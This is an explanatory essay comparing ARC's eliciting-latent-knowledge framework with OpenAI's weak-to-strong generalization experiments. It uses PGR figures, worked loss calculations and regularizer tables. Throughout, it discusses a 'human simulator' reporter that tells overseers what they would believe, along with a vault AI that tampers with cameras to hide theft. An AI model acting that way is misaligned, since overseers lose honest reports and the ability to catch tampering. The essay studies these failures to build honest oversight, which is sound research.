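# Weak-to-strong training methods and the strategies proposed for eliciting latent knowledge: which match, and whether known counterexamples predict failures

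## Two research programs with one worry

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows when the people training it cannot check the answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what their developers intend. They considered a series of training strategies and looked for a situation in which each could fail. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which OpenAI published two years later, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large language models on the answers of smaller, less accurate ones. The large models nearly always ended up more accurate than the smaller ones, a result called weak-to-strong generalization.

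Both research programs address the same worry about training models on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to steer a model, people judge the model's outputs, and training rewards the ones they rate highly. Once a model understands a situation better than its judges do, this training rewards answers the judges believe, true or not, and a model could score perfectly by predicting what the judges will say. ARC studied this problem theoretically and looked for the worst case, while OpenAI looked for a version that researchers could measure on existing models.

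### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. People can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a model called the predictor, which predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system searches many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

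People can follow some of these sequences, but many are too complex. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can produce footage as reassuring as one that stops the thief, which leaves the search no basis for choosing between them. But if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond *because* a robber will tamper with it, the tampering must figure somewhere in the computation behind the forecast. ARC calls this latent knowledge, and means little more than this by "knowledge". More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan could defeat those too, and they think it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

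*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes asking the model instead. The method adds a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter is honest, people can reject every plan for which the answer is no, without having to understand how the trick works.

Training the reporter is the hard part because people can't supply correct answers about plans they can't follow. ARC's first strategy is to train only on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and a person watching can understand everything it does, including any clumsy tampering. The reporter learns from people's answers to questions about these episodes, and the developers hope it stays honest when a stronger AI runs the vault. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight because the predictor already understands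 the scene, and the reporter may only need to put that understanding into words.

### Two reporters with the same score

To see how the strategy could go wrong, suppose the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net. In this diagram, each node stands for a fact about the world (such as whether the diamond is in the room, or the voltage on a wire), and arrows show which facts depend on which others, with probabilities attached. The predictor fixes the nodes for the footage so far and the planned actions, calculates the probability of each value of every other node, and reads off the node for the future footage. The person who labels the training data also has a Bayes net, but with different nodes.

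ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which computes each node of the human's net from nodes in the predictor's net. In ARC's illustration, the predictor's net has a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human's net has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond among these points, sets the human's node accordingly, and answers based on that node's value.

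The human simulator uses almost nothing that the predictor has worked out. It takes the first part of the footage, the actions and the predicted second part, and computes what a person who saw them would conclude. ARC describes the direct translator as filling in what the human *should* believe, whereas the human simulator fills in what the human *would* believe.

When a thief walks out with the diamond in full view of the camera, both reporters answer that it is gone. All the training cases are like this one, so both reporters get every training question right and have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Then the stronger AI finds a plan that corrupts the camera's memory through a quirk of transistor physics that no human knows about. The direct translator reports that the diamond is missing, but the human simulator reports that it is safe, because anyone watching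 would think so. The training data doesn't determine which reporter the developers get.

All this assumes that the human labels are correct. If people make mistakes in the training set, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes. ARC works mostly with clean labels and leaves that case to an appendix, but the weak-to-strong experiments have mistaken labels throughout.

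### Builder and breaker

ARC's method is a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who tries to defeat them. In the round about the vault, the builder proposed training on easy questions, and the breaker responded with a test case in which the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets. The builder named the direct translator as the reporter that training should produce, and the breaker described a bad reporter that it might produce instead, the human simulator. The builder may reply that the scenario is implausible or that training would produce the good reporter. If that reply succeeds, the breaker needs a new case, and if it fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

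To win the game, the breaker needs a counterexample in which the model understands the question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer despite knowing better. ARC treats the model as knowing better if it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but denies that the event happened. Errors the model makes because it lacks the knowledge don't count, and neither do borderline cases, such as a dispute over what "tampering" means.

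Christiano and colleagues agree that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net. They still require a strategy to work in that test case, because the case is neither inconsistent nor physically impossible and the strategy is meant to work however a model turns out to reason. They set the bar this high because they fear that a method that works on human-level systems could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. As a result, their counterexamples show that training *could* select the human simulator, but not how often it would.

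### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns and colleagues wanted evidence on how real models behave. Nobody can yet run the experiment they care about, in which humans supervise a model far beyond human ability, so they moved the whole arrangement down a step and let a small model stand in for the human. It has three parts:

1. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task. This is the weak supervisor. Its predictions on fresh examples, errors and all, become the weak labels.
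2. They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels. With the ordinary loss and nothing added, this is naive fine-tuning.
3. They fine-tune the same large model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do the task. This is the strong ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

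Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. Then PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 12/20, or 60%. A student that copied its supervisor on every question would get 60% of them right and have a PGR of zero. EleutherAI, a research group that has worked with the same setup, points out the odd consequence that the student must not become too good at predicting the labels it trains on.

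To show that a reporter "knows better", ARC has to reason about what the predictor must have computed. Burns and colleagues instead use the ceiling's accuracy as a stand-in for everything the strong model knows about the task, and they count the student's shortfall from it as knowledge that the weak labels did not draw out.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested base models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language-processing benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, all converted to two-way classification. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move in a position. The third was reward modeling on OpenAI's own ChatGPT data, where the model predicted which of several responses a human rater preferred.

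The naive fine-tuning results are three years old and come from models that have long been surpassed, but later work starts from them. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing. On the language benchmarks, the typical student recovered more than 20% of the gap even with a tiny supervisor, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. In chess, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but they recovered almost none with the smallest supervisors, and for a given supervisor, larger students recovered less. In reward modeling, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This result is the discouraging one because reward modeling is the task closest to how developers actually align models.

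Burns and colleagues also tested three ways to improve on these figures: an auxiliary confidence loss, bootstrapping through intermediate-sized models, and generative fine-tuning.

### Where the OpenAI paper takes up ARC's problem

OpenAI's researchers cite ARC's report and describe their setting as "a general methodology for empirically studying problems like ELK and honesty". The company's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), states the hope in nearly the same words as ARC: strong models already have the abilities, so "we just need to elicit their latent knowledge."

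Weak-to-strong researchers also worry about the human simulator. If the weak labels contain systematic errors that are easy to learn, the student may learn to predict how the supervisor would classify each example. Such a student is a supervisor simulator, the weak-to-strong analogue of ARC's bad reporter.

The naively fine-tuned students partly learned to imitate their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test inputs on which the student gives the supervisor's answer, and found it consistently high, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy. Agreement can exceed accuracy only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, a student that agrees with its supervisor 80% of the time, when the supervisor is right 70% of the time, must repeat a wrong answer on at least 10% of the inputs. But larger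 students repeated fewer of the errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. ARC's analysis contrasts two pure types of reporter, and these students fell somewhere between them.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiments may make the method look better than it is. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, while a GPT-4-class model has had little need to learn what errors a much smaller model makes. Imitating the supervisor may therefore have been harder for these students than imitating humans will be for later systems. Second, the pretraining data came from humans and probably contained material similar to many of the test tasks. Knowledge beyond the human level may be harder to elicit.

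Looking ahead to better methods, Burns and colleagues list three properties that the desired generalization should have, and that researchers might be able to measure without access to correct answers:

- It should be able to disagree with the weak supervision when the supervision is wrong.
- It should be "natural" or "salient" to the model, so that bringing it out does not require changing the model much. Salience here means how readily a concept can be drawn out of the representations that the model already has.
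- It should be consistent, in the sense of basic logic and also across different prompts and under cross-examination.

A direct translator ought to have all of these properties. It contradicts the human in the tampering case, it reuses what the predictor has already computed, and its answers all derive from one picture of the world. ARC's regularizers are also meant to identify the honest reporter by something other than its score. They are terms added to the training loss to penalize some property of the reporter other than wrong answers. The list is therefore a natural place to start looking for matches between the two programs. A breaker would also start there, because a human simulator might have some of the same properties. People's beliefs are fairly consistent, and a model that has read a great deal of human writing may represent those beliefs very readily.

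### Later comparisons

Several researchers have since connected the two programs, but none of the works below compares ARC's strategies one by one with weak-to-strong methods.

Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, distinguishes two kinds of methods. Scalable oversight methods strengthen the overseer, for instance by giving human judges AI assistants or by having two copies of a model debate. Weak-to-strong methods leave the overseer weak and try to improve what the student learns from the labels. Radhakrishnan calls these "two orthogonal approaches to the same problem" and recommends combining them. He doesn't mention ELK, but ARC's strategies divide in much the same way, into those that produce better training data and those that regularize the reporter. ARC argues, however, that better data will not be enough, even on the generous assumption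 that debate and related methods work as intended.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, is more hopeful on that point in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Leike holds that either approach would be enough alone if it worked perfectly. Leike's example of a weak-to-strong task is to train a model on questions that humans can answer, so that it generalizes the concept "truth" to questions they can't. This is ARC's first strategy, except that it allows for human answers that are less accurate than the model's own could be. Leike concedes that using such a model where nobody can check it takes a "leap of faith on generalization", and would rather use the technique to validate other methods.

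The difference between clean and mistaken labels matters a good deal in theory. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes ELK and calls the human simulator an "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator need not be human. It defines an agent as robustly capable if the agent acts optimally for its objective under every change in its circumstances. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is the evaluation simulator. It also proves that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce the simulator.

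The second result applies to ARC's vault, where the labels are clean. Weak-to-strong training is closer to the first result, which would predict no gain for the students if its conditions held. The students gained because they did not meet those conditions. They trained briefly on limited data, and some of the supervisor's errors may have been too irregular to learn. Burns and colleagues expected that with unlimited data, naive fine-tuning should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. The second result applies only to strategies that do not favor one equally capable agent over another, and a regularizer makes a strategy favor some agents over others.

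The weak-to-strong gain may also come from something other than elicitation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) separates two sources of the gain, knowledge that was latent in the student and complementary knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked. The similarity between supervisor and student before weak-to-strong training strongly predicts the size of the gain, which is hard to explain if the gain comes only from the student's latent knowledge. A supervisor trained on correct labels can teach its student something new, whereas the human in ARC's scenario can't teach the predictor anything about the tampering. A high PGR is therefore weaker evidence about ELK than it looks, at least until someone has separated the two sources for the task in question.

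In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) use both vocabularies in a single argument. They take the success of naive fine-tuning as evidence that a pretrained model can correct its teacher when the truth fits the labels more simply than the teacher's misreadings do. They argue that systematic errors are harder to correct, because a simple bad habit, such as agreeing with the user, can account for many of the labels at once. They propose attaching to each training example a description of how reliable its evaluator was, then describing a better evaluator than any in training when the model is used. They tested this on one-digit addition, with a reward that favored agreeing with users' wrong sums. The model approved an average of 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% without the descriptions, but the habit persisted throughout three of the nine training runs.

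## What counts as a match, and what a counterexample predicts

It is better to grade the match between two methods by what each adds to the training loss or changes in the training data than by how each is described. ARC and the weak-to-strong researchers often describe their methods in similar words, which can hide large differences in training. For example, "encourage the model to use what it knows" would fit nearly everything either group has tried.

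### Three grades of match

- *Same quantity.* The weak-to-strong method penalizes the thing that the ELK strategy penalizes.
- *Same mechanism.* The method penalizes something else, but the penalty should hurt a simulator for the same reason.
- *Same intuition.* The two share a hope about what will favor honest answers, and nothing more specific.

For strategies that change the training data, the comparison is between the changes to the data.

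The grade determines how much of ARC's counterexample carries over. If the quantity is the same, the counterexample applies unchanged to the weak-to-strong method, provided its conditions hold there. If only the mechanism is the same, the counterexample applies when it exploits that mechanism. It often does, because ARC's breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of strategies at once. For example, Christiano and colleagues leave the details of their complexity penalty open because they think essentially every version has the same weakness. If the two methods share only an intuition, the counterexample predicts nothing, and someone would have to replay the builder and breaker game from the start.

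Weight decay is easy to match to one of ARC's strategies, which penalizes complex reporters. The strategy's pseudocode measures complexity as the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which under plain gradient descent amounts to the same penalty. Burns and colleagues tried strengthening it to stop students from imitating the weak labels, so it shares the penalty's purpose too. But the two methods penalize different weights. ARC's penalty applies to a reporter with its own parameters, while a weak-to-strong student is a single model, so weight decay acts on everything it learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits how far fine-tuning can change the pretrained model. LoRA restricts the rank of the change to each layer rather than the size of the weights, so it matches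 ARC's penalty in mechanism only.

The auxiliary confidence loss is harder to grade. It trains the student on a mixture of the weak label and the student's own answer, rounded to a firm yes or no, which reduces the penalty when a confident student contradicts the label. Burns and colleagues describe this as regularization "towards what the strong pretrained model already internally knows", which would also describe ARC's aim. But none of ARC's regularizers measures confidence. They are also meant to penalize the simulator more than the translator, and the confidence term doesn't do that, because it penalizes a student that is 99% sure of the supervisor's label on every question as little as one that is 99% sure of the truth.

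The confidence loss shares only an intuition with ARC's regularizers. It would be closer to a strategy that rewarded the reporter for contradicting its human, because both lower the penalty for disagreement, and that pairing could arguably receive the middle grade. The grade depends on the pair, so the same method can match one strategy closely and another loosely.

### When training selects the translator

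Let L be a model's average loss on the training labels, R the regularizer's penalty, and λ the weight that the developers give to the penalty. Training minimizes L + λR. The direct translator has the lower total, and wins, only if

L(translator) − L(simulator) < λ [R(simulator) − R(translator)]

The left side is the simulator's head start in fitting the labels. The right side is the extra penalty that the simulator pays.

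ARC's main discussion assumes error-free labels, so the left side is zero and the regularizer only has to break a tie. Any positive λ works if the simulator's penalty is larger than the translator's. In most of ARC's counterexamples to its regularizers, the translator's penalty is larger, so no value of λ helps.

Weak labels contain errors, so the simulator starts with a lower loss than the translator. Suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong, that they are hard labels (a plain yes or no), and that the translator gives every true answer a probability of 0.99. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label, measured in nats. The translator's loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, on a correct label and −ln 0.01, or about 4.61, on a wrong one. Its average loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 4.61, or about 1.39 nats. The simulator gives every label a probability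 of 0.99, whether the label is right or wrong, so its loss is about 0.01 nats, which is about 1.38 nats lower than the translator's.

ARC's pseudocode sets λ to 0.1. At that setting, the simulator's penalty would have to exceed the translator's by about 13.8 units before training selected the translator. A developer could raise λ, but the simulator and the confident translator are not the only candidates:

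| Student | Mean loss on the labels (nats) | True answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 99% sure of the label | 0.01 | 70% |
| Translator, 70% sure of the truth | 0.61 | 100% |
| Student that always answers fifty-fifty | 0.69 | 50% |
| Translator, 99% sure of the truth | 1.39 | 100% |

On these labels, a student that always answers fifty-fifty has half the loss of a student that always gives the true answer confidently. The fifty-fifty student is also extremely simple, so a heavy penalty on complexity could select it. Lowering the translator's confidence to 70% greatly reduces its loss, and the simulator's advantage in loss falls to 0.60 nats. The translator's accuracy stays the same, because accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher probability.

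Soft labels, which carry the supervisor's probabilities, shrink the head start further. Suppose the supervisor gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on every question and is right 70% of the time. On average, its labels then give the true answer a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. A translator that also gives the true answer 0.58 has a loss of 0.68 nats, and a simulator that reproduces the supervisor's probabilities has a loss of 0.61. The head start is only 0.07 nats, about a twentieth of what it is with hard labels and a confident translator. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language benchmarks and for reward modeling, but hard labels for chess, where each label was the single move the supervisor rated most likely. The head start a regularizer has to overcome may therefore differ greatly between parts of the same paper.

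All these figures are for a student that can predict the supervisor's errors. If the errors are random, no student can predict them on new questions, and the hedging translator has the lowest possible loss. The size of the head start therefore depends on how predictable the errors are, as well as how frequent.

Burns and colleagues tested this directly in an appendix. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of a set of science questions. The supervisors used only the first 10 to 1,000 features, while the students used all of them, so a student could in principle copy any supervisor exactly. The students were barely more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with them on many more test questions than the supervisors got right. When the researchers instead used correct labels with some flipped at random to match the supervisors' accuracy, the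 students were substantially more accurate than their labels. When the labels contained both kinds of error, the students removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's, ending up with roughly the original supervisor's accuracy.

They found a similar pattern in full fine-tuning on the language benchmarks. They made several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places, such as on the longest prompts or on random ones, and the PGR varied widely. Students quickly learned the errors on long prompts. With random errors, their accuracy often kept rising throughout training.

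The selection condition describes the minimum of the training loss, so it is a better guide to the direction of training than to where a given run will end. Training may stop well short of that minimum, as it did when naively fine-tuned students beat their supervisors. Those students still showed signs of moving toward the simulator. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell, well before the end of the first pass through the training data.

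### ARC's treatment of data errors

In their appendix on labeling errors, Christiano and colleagues concede that with too many errors, it would no longer matter which reporter training would otherwise favor. They report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described much the same problem earlier, expected such errors to be a central obstacle for sufficiently powerful AI. They set the issue aside for three reasons. First, they see several promising ways to reduce or tolerate errors. Second, naive training could produce the simulator even from perfect data. Third, a strategy that favored the translator on perfect data would also tolerate a small number of errors, so it makes sense to find such a strategy first and then measure how many errors it can tolerate.

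In terms of the selection condition, this margin is the right side of the inequality, and the remedies in the appendix either shrink the left side or keep it small:

- *Penalize only clearly worse answers.* For each answer, the developers generate an alternative. The answer gets a loss of 1 if a human is confident that it is worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. Arbitrary choices in the human's answers then stop counting against the translator. The scheme has trouble with probabilities. If the diamond stays in the room, a forecast that gave this a 10% chance is not unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90%. ARC thinks that a different setup of the predictor would solve this.
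- *Train AI critics.* A critic points out ways in which the human's judgment could be mistaken. The human may often end up unsure and give no label, which is fine as long as enough confident cases remain.
- *Learn from fewer examples.* If 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. But some ways of learning faster, such as letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor, could themselves favor the simulator.
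- *Recheck or drop influential outliers.* If a handful of examples decide which reporter wins, developers might find them by measuring how strongly each one affects the reporter's answers in cases where the two reporters would disagree. They could then relabel those examples or throw them out.

These remedies suit labels that are already almost perfect. The appendix considers error rates as low as one in a billion. In the worked example, each wrong label adds about 4.6 nats to the confident translator's loss, so at one error in a billion the simulator's average advantage would be less than five billionths of a nat. At an error rate of 30%, the advantage is 300 million times larger. Looking for outliers makes little sense when three labels in ten are wrong, particularly if the errors follow a pattern.

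Burns and colleagues tried two rough counterparts. In one, they trained only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about, which resembles letting an unsure human give no label. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. In the other, they used a loss function designed to be more forgiving of wrong labels, which did not improve on the ordinary loss. Neither experiment is strong evidence against ARC's versions, since the researchers did not fully tune their methods and neither method included a critic or a human comparison of answers. The results do suggest that the problem ARC postponed is hard to avoid in weak-to-strong training.

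### From a counterexample to a prediction

A counterexample describes an imaginary situation, so one must state the conditions it requires before using it to predict the result of a real experiment. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists the features that had defeated every training strategy so far. Some concern the predictor, such as a model of the world so unlike the human's that translation between them is very complex. Others concern the human, whose model is much simpler and therefore takes little computation to simulate. The rest concern the available cases. For example, the human can't think of questions that would be hard for a simulator, and some tampering leaves no sign that a human could notice.

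The next step is to find a stand-in for each condition in the testbed. Researchers can't measure the size of a Bayes net in a language model, but they can measure the difference in training compute between student and supervisor, or how well a student learns to predict the supervisor's labels. They can also preserve ARC's requirement that the model know better than its supervisor by looking at questions the ceiling model gets right and the supervisor gets wrong.

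Then one has to predict a specific failure, preferably before looking at the results. "The method won't work" is too vague, because methods fail for many ordinary reasons. If the student fails because it simulates the supervisor, it should repeat the supervisor's errors in particular, and do so more often when the counterexample's conditions hold more strongly. ARC also suggests expecting that you "get what you train for", so the breaker should look for a case in which the model does whatever minimizes the loss. In weak-to-strong training, that usually means predicting the weak label.

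Naive fine-tuning shows how the procedure works. If the student can easily predict its supervisor's label, PGR should fall toward zero. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to each prompt that gave the supervisor's label and asked the student what it thought. Average PGR across the tasks was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. This matches the prediction, although the researchers had to create the condition by hand, so the result leaves open how easily a future model could imitate its human supervisors.

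A comparison between prediction and experiment can come out in four ways:

- *Predicted and seen.* The conditions held and the failure followed, as in the experiment with the supervisor's verdict in the prompt.
- *Predicted and not seen.* The conditions seemed to hold, but the student did well anyway. If one takes a student's size as a measure of how well it can imitate, for example, larger students should repeat more of their supervisors' errors, and they repeated fewer. Either the counterexample is less of a threat in practice or size was a poor stand-in for the ability to imitate.
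- *Seen but not predicted.* The method failed for a reason that the counterexample does not cover, such as poor tuning or a problem that nobody at ARC had thought of.
- *Not testable yet.* No available experiment can meet the conditions.

The last outcome is easy to mistake for good news. Kovarik (2024) argues that a model of a situation must meet certain conditions before we can learn anything from it about a given argument, and illustrates this with a dispute over whether a rocket will fail to land on the Moon. For example, a simulation that kept the Moon still could not settle a worry about the Moon's motion, however many virtual rockets landed safely. Similarly, training students to answer questions widely discussed online cannot settle a worry about knowledge for which people have no concepts.

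A counterexample is only a claim that a failure could happen, so even a fair test with a good result would not refute it. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano rules out a training algorithm as soon as he can tell one plausible story in which it goes badly wrong, though he admits that he often doesn't know whether or when the story would come true. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, prove that weak-to-strong generalization is possible by eliciting latent knowledge from a pretrained model. Their theorem is compatible with ARC's counterexamples, since elicitation may work under some conditions and fail under others. Scale could be one of those conditions. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a caricature, that a method that breaks down at a billion parameters in their tidy test case might keep working until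 a trillion in a messier real model.

Repeated good results under the right conditions should still make the failure seem less likely. To refute the counterexample itself, one would have to show that its conditions can't all be true at once, or that training would not produce the bad reporter even if they were. Christiano once found such a flaw in a story of his own, in which an AI simulated the world atom by atom. The simulation would have had to include the computer running it, which is impossible. He then found a more complicated version without the flaw, and went back to looking for a better algorithm.

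## Penalties on complexity and computing time, and ordinary regularization of the student

The first two regularizers that ARC considered penalize a reporter for being complicated and for taking a long time to answer. Both rely on the assumption that simulating a person takes more work than translating what the predictor has already worked out. Burns and colleagues tried training their students with several standard tools for stopping a network from fitting its training labels too closely. Most of these tools resemble the complexity penalty in some way.

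### Why simulation should cost more

A human simulator has to contain the whole human Bayes net, with all its concepts and the relationships between them, and a procedure for inference in that net. A direct translator only needs to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's nodes. Christiano and colleagues' first guess is therefore that translation is simpler and that a penalty on complexity would select it.

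The advantage should be greater for a reporter with a narrow task. Developers could train one reporter only to identify which locations contain diamonds, or to answer a single fixed question. A translator for that question needs very few definitions, while a simulator still needs most of the human's model to answer well. With one trustworthy narrow reporter, developers could then train a general reporter to match its answers.

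The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, the translator has to pick out the people among them. If it represents molecules, the translator must first assemble them into bodies, and atoms or fields would add further steps. Each layer makes the translator longer, while the simulator stays the same length because the human's net hasn't changed. Eventually the simulator is simpler, even for a single question. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't very realistic and that the layers couldn't continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But they find it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing deep learning models.

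The penalty on computing time has a similar rationale. A simulator has to run inference through the human's net to answer even one question, whereas a translator can look the answer up. A very large predictor weakens this argument too. If its net has 10^13 nodes, the translator might have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question, which takes time even if each lookup is fast.

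This time, though, the simulator's computing time isn't obviously fixed. ARC's simulator does inference as well as it can, and the world contains inference problems of every difficulty. The translator can save time by reusing inference the predictor has already done. That saving might grow with the predictor, which would give the translator a lasting advantage.

To defeat this penalty, the breaker supposes that the training questions are fairly easy. If a moderate amount of inference in the human's net answers all of them, the simulator's computing time is a constant again, and with a large enough predictor, translation is slower than simulation. Adding very hard problems, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, may not help, because the translator might be unable to solve them either. The builder needs questions whose answers are slow to infer but quick to look up. Such questions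 may be scarce, because the ones people can label with confidence tend to be the ones they can work out themselves.

Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones, and they can't rule out that a clever dataset would get around it. They would also accept a weaker result, in which the translator isn't the best reporter but translation is still a useful shortcut. The best reporter would then contain translation, and developers might be able to extract it.

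### A worked case in the Game of Life

ARC's report makes both counterexamples more precise by setting them in an imaginary world that runs on John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor uses these rules to assign a probability to each possible history of the grid, and it discards the histories that conflict with the observations.

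People in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they infer objects from the changing counts. For instance, an object of type D has size 5 and moves diagonally at speed 1. One of type E has size 13 and moves orthogonally at speed 2. A typical question is how likely a D is to be at a certain place at a certain time.

The translator stores the pattern of cells that makes up a D, searches for it in every history to which the predictor still assigns some probability, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The simulator instead calculates the counts each history would produce, runs the human's inference on them, and reports the probability a person would assign to a D being there.

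The translator is very simple when objects have five cells. If the objects people recognize have far more cells, the translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells, because it has to store the whole pattern. The simulator only stores how objects behave, such as how they move and what they turn into after a collision. Christiano and colleagues argue that this information grows more slowly than the patterns do.

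They give growth rates but no figures. As an illustration, suppose the translator needs one bit per cell, and the simulator needs 1,000 bits plus ten times the square root of the number of cells:

| Cells in the pattern | Length of translator (bits) | Length of simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 1,370 | 1,370 | 1,370 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 11,000 |

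A complexity penalty selects the translator below about 1,370 cells and the simulator above that. There would still be a threshold with different constants, but at a different number of cells.

Computing time behaves the same way. To find an object, the translator must check every cell of the pattern against the grid, while the simulator must check whether a history of objects fits the counts. ARC assumes that people who think in larger objects also make coarser observations, so as objects get larger, the simulator's check slows down less than the translator's.

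The counterexample to the complexity penalty, however, needs objects that are intricate as well as large. A million-cell pattern built from repeated parts has a short description, which a translator could store instead of the cells. The counterexample also needs people who can describe the objects' behavior without knowing about the intricacy. Much of biology meets both conditions, so they don't seem far-fetched.

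### Six ways to restrain a student

The penalty on computing time has no counterpart in the weak-to-strong experiments. Christiano and colleagues note that it works only if the reporter's parameters control how long the reporter spends on a question. A language model that answers in a single pass does the same amount of computation whatever it has learned, so a translator and a simulator would receive the same penalty. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer vary in how much they compute, so penalizing the length of that reasoning would be one way to test the penalty in a weak-to-strong experiment.

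The complexity penalty has several counterparts, and ARC itself names two of them, weight decay and early stopping, as possible versions. Burns and colleagues tried both, along with four other methods:

| Method | How it restrains the student | Match with ARC's penalty | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Keeps the weights small | Same formula, different weights | No significant improvement |
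| Dropout | Switches off random units during training | Same intuition | No significant improvement |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Limits the rank of the change to each layer | Same mechanism | No improvement at any rank tried |
| Probe, then fine-tune | Trains a linear classifier on frozen representations first, then all layers | Same intuition | No improvement |
| Weight averaging | Uses a running average of the weights during training | Same intuition | No improvement |
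| Early stopping | Limits how far training moves the student | Same mechanism | Some improvement |

The fourth method comes close to a better grade. Its first stage trains only a linear classifier on frozen representations, which strictly limits the reporter's complexity. But the second stage trains every layer and so removes the limit. The method is meant to protect the pretrained representations from damage, not to choose the simplest reporter.

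The five null results are weak evidence about ARC's counterexample. Burns and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and say that better tuning might have helped. A stronger penalty should make students copy more of their supervisors' errors if simulation is simpler than translation, as the counterexample requires, and fewer if translation is simpler. But for these methods, Burns and colleagues report only that performance did not improve, which fits several explanations. The penalties may have affected both kinds of student equally, or been too blunt, since they restrained everything the model had learned. Telling these explanations apart would require varying the strength of the penalty and tracking how often students agree with their supervisors on questions the supervisors get wrong.

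Another of their experiments came closer to that by adding random noise to the weak labels. The students became worse at simulating the supervisor, especially early in training, but their final performance didn't improve. Making simulation harder is apparently not enough to make a student more accurate, perhaps because the noise also obscures the useful information in the labels.

Burns and colleagues note in a footnote that their students were already bad at imitating weak labels, so there was little imitation for a penalty to prevent. Regularization could matter more for a student that fits the labels well. That is plausible, but a mild penalty may not be enough for such a student. The linear classifiers that could copy their supervisors exactly still copied errors when trained with a light penalty on squared weights.

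### Stopping early

Early stopping, the exception among the six, ends training when performance on held-out examples is best. In weak-to-strong training, the result depends on which labels developers use to measure that performance.

Early stopping works fairly well when true labels determine the stopping point. Compared with training to the end, it raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language benchmarks and about 5 points in reward modeling, a substantial gain given how little of the gap students usually recovered on that task. But nobody could use this method in the situation that matters, where human supervisors lack the correct answers. Burns and colleagues call it cheating and use it only to show how much accuracy students lose by training for too long. Their figures may also be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy measurements tends to be best partly by luck.

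Stopping on weak labels is a legitimate method, and Burns and colleagues used it as standard on the language benchmarks. It recovered about 10 points less than stopping on true labels and roughly 5 points more than training to the end.

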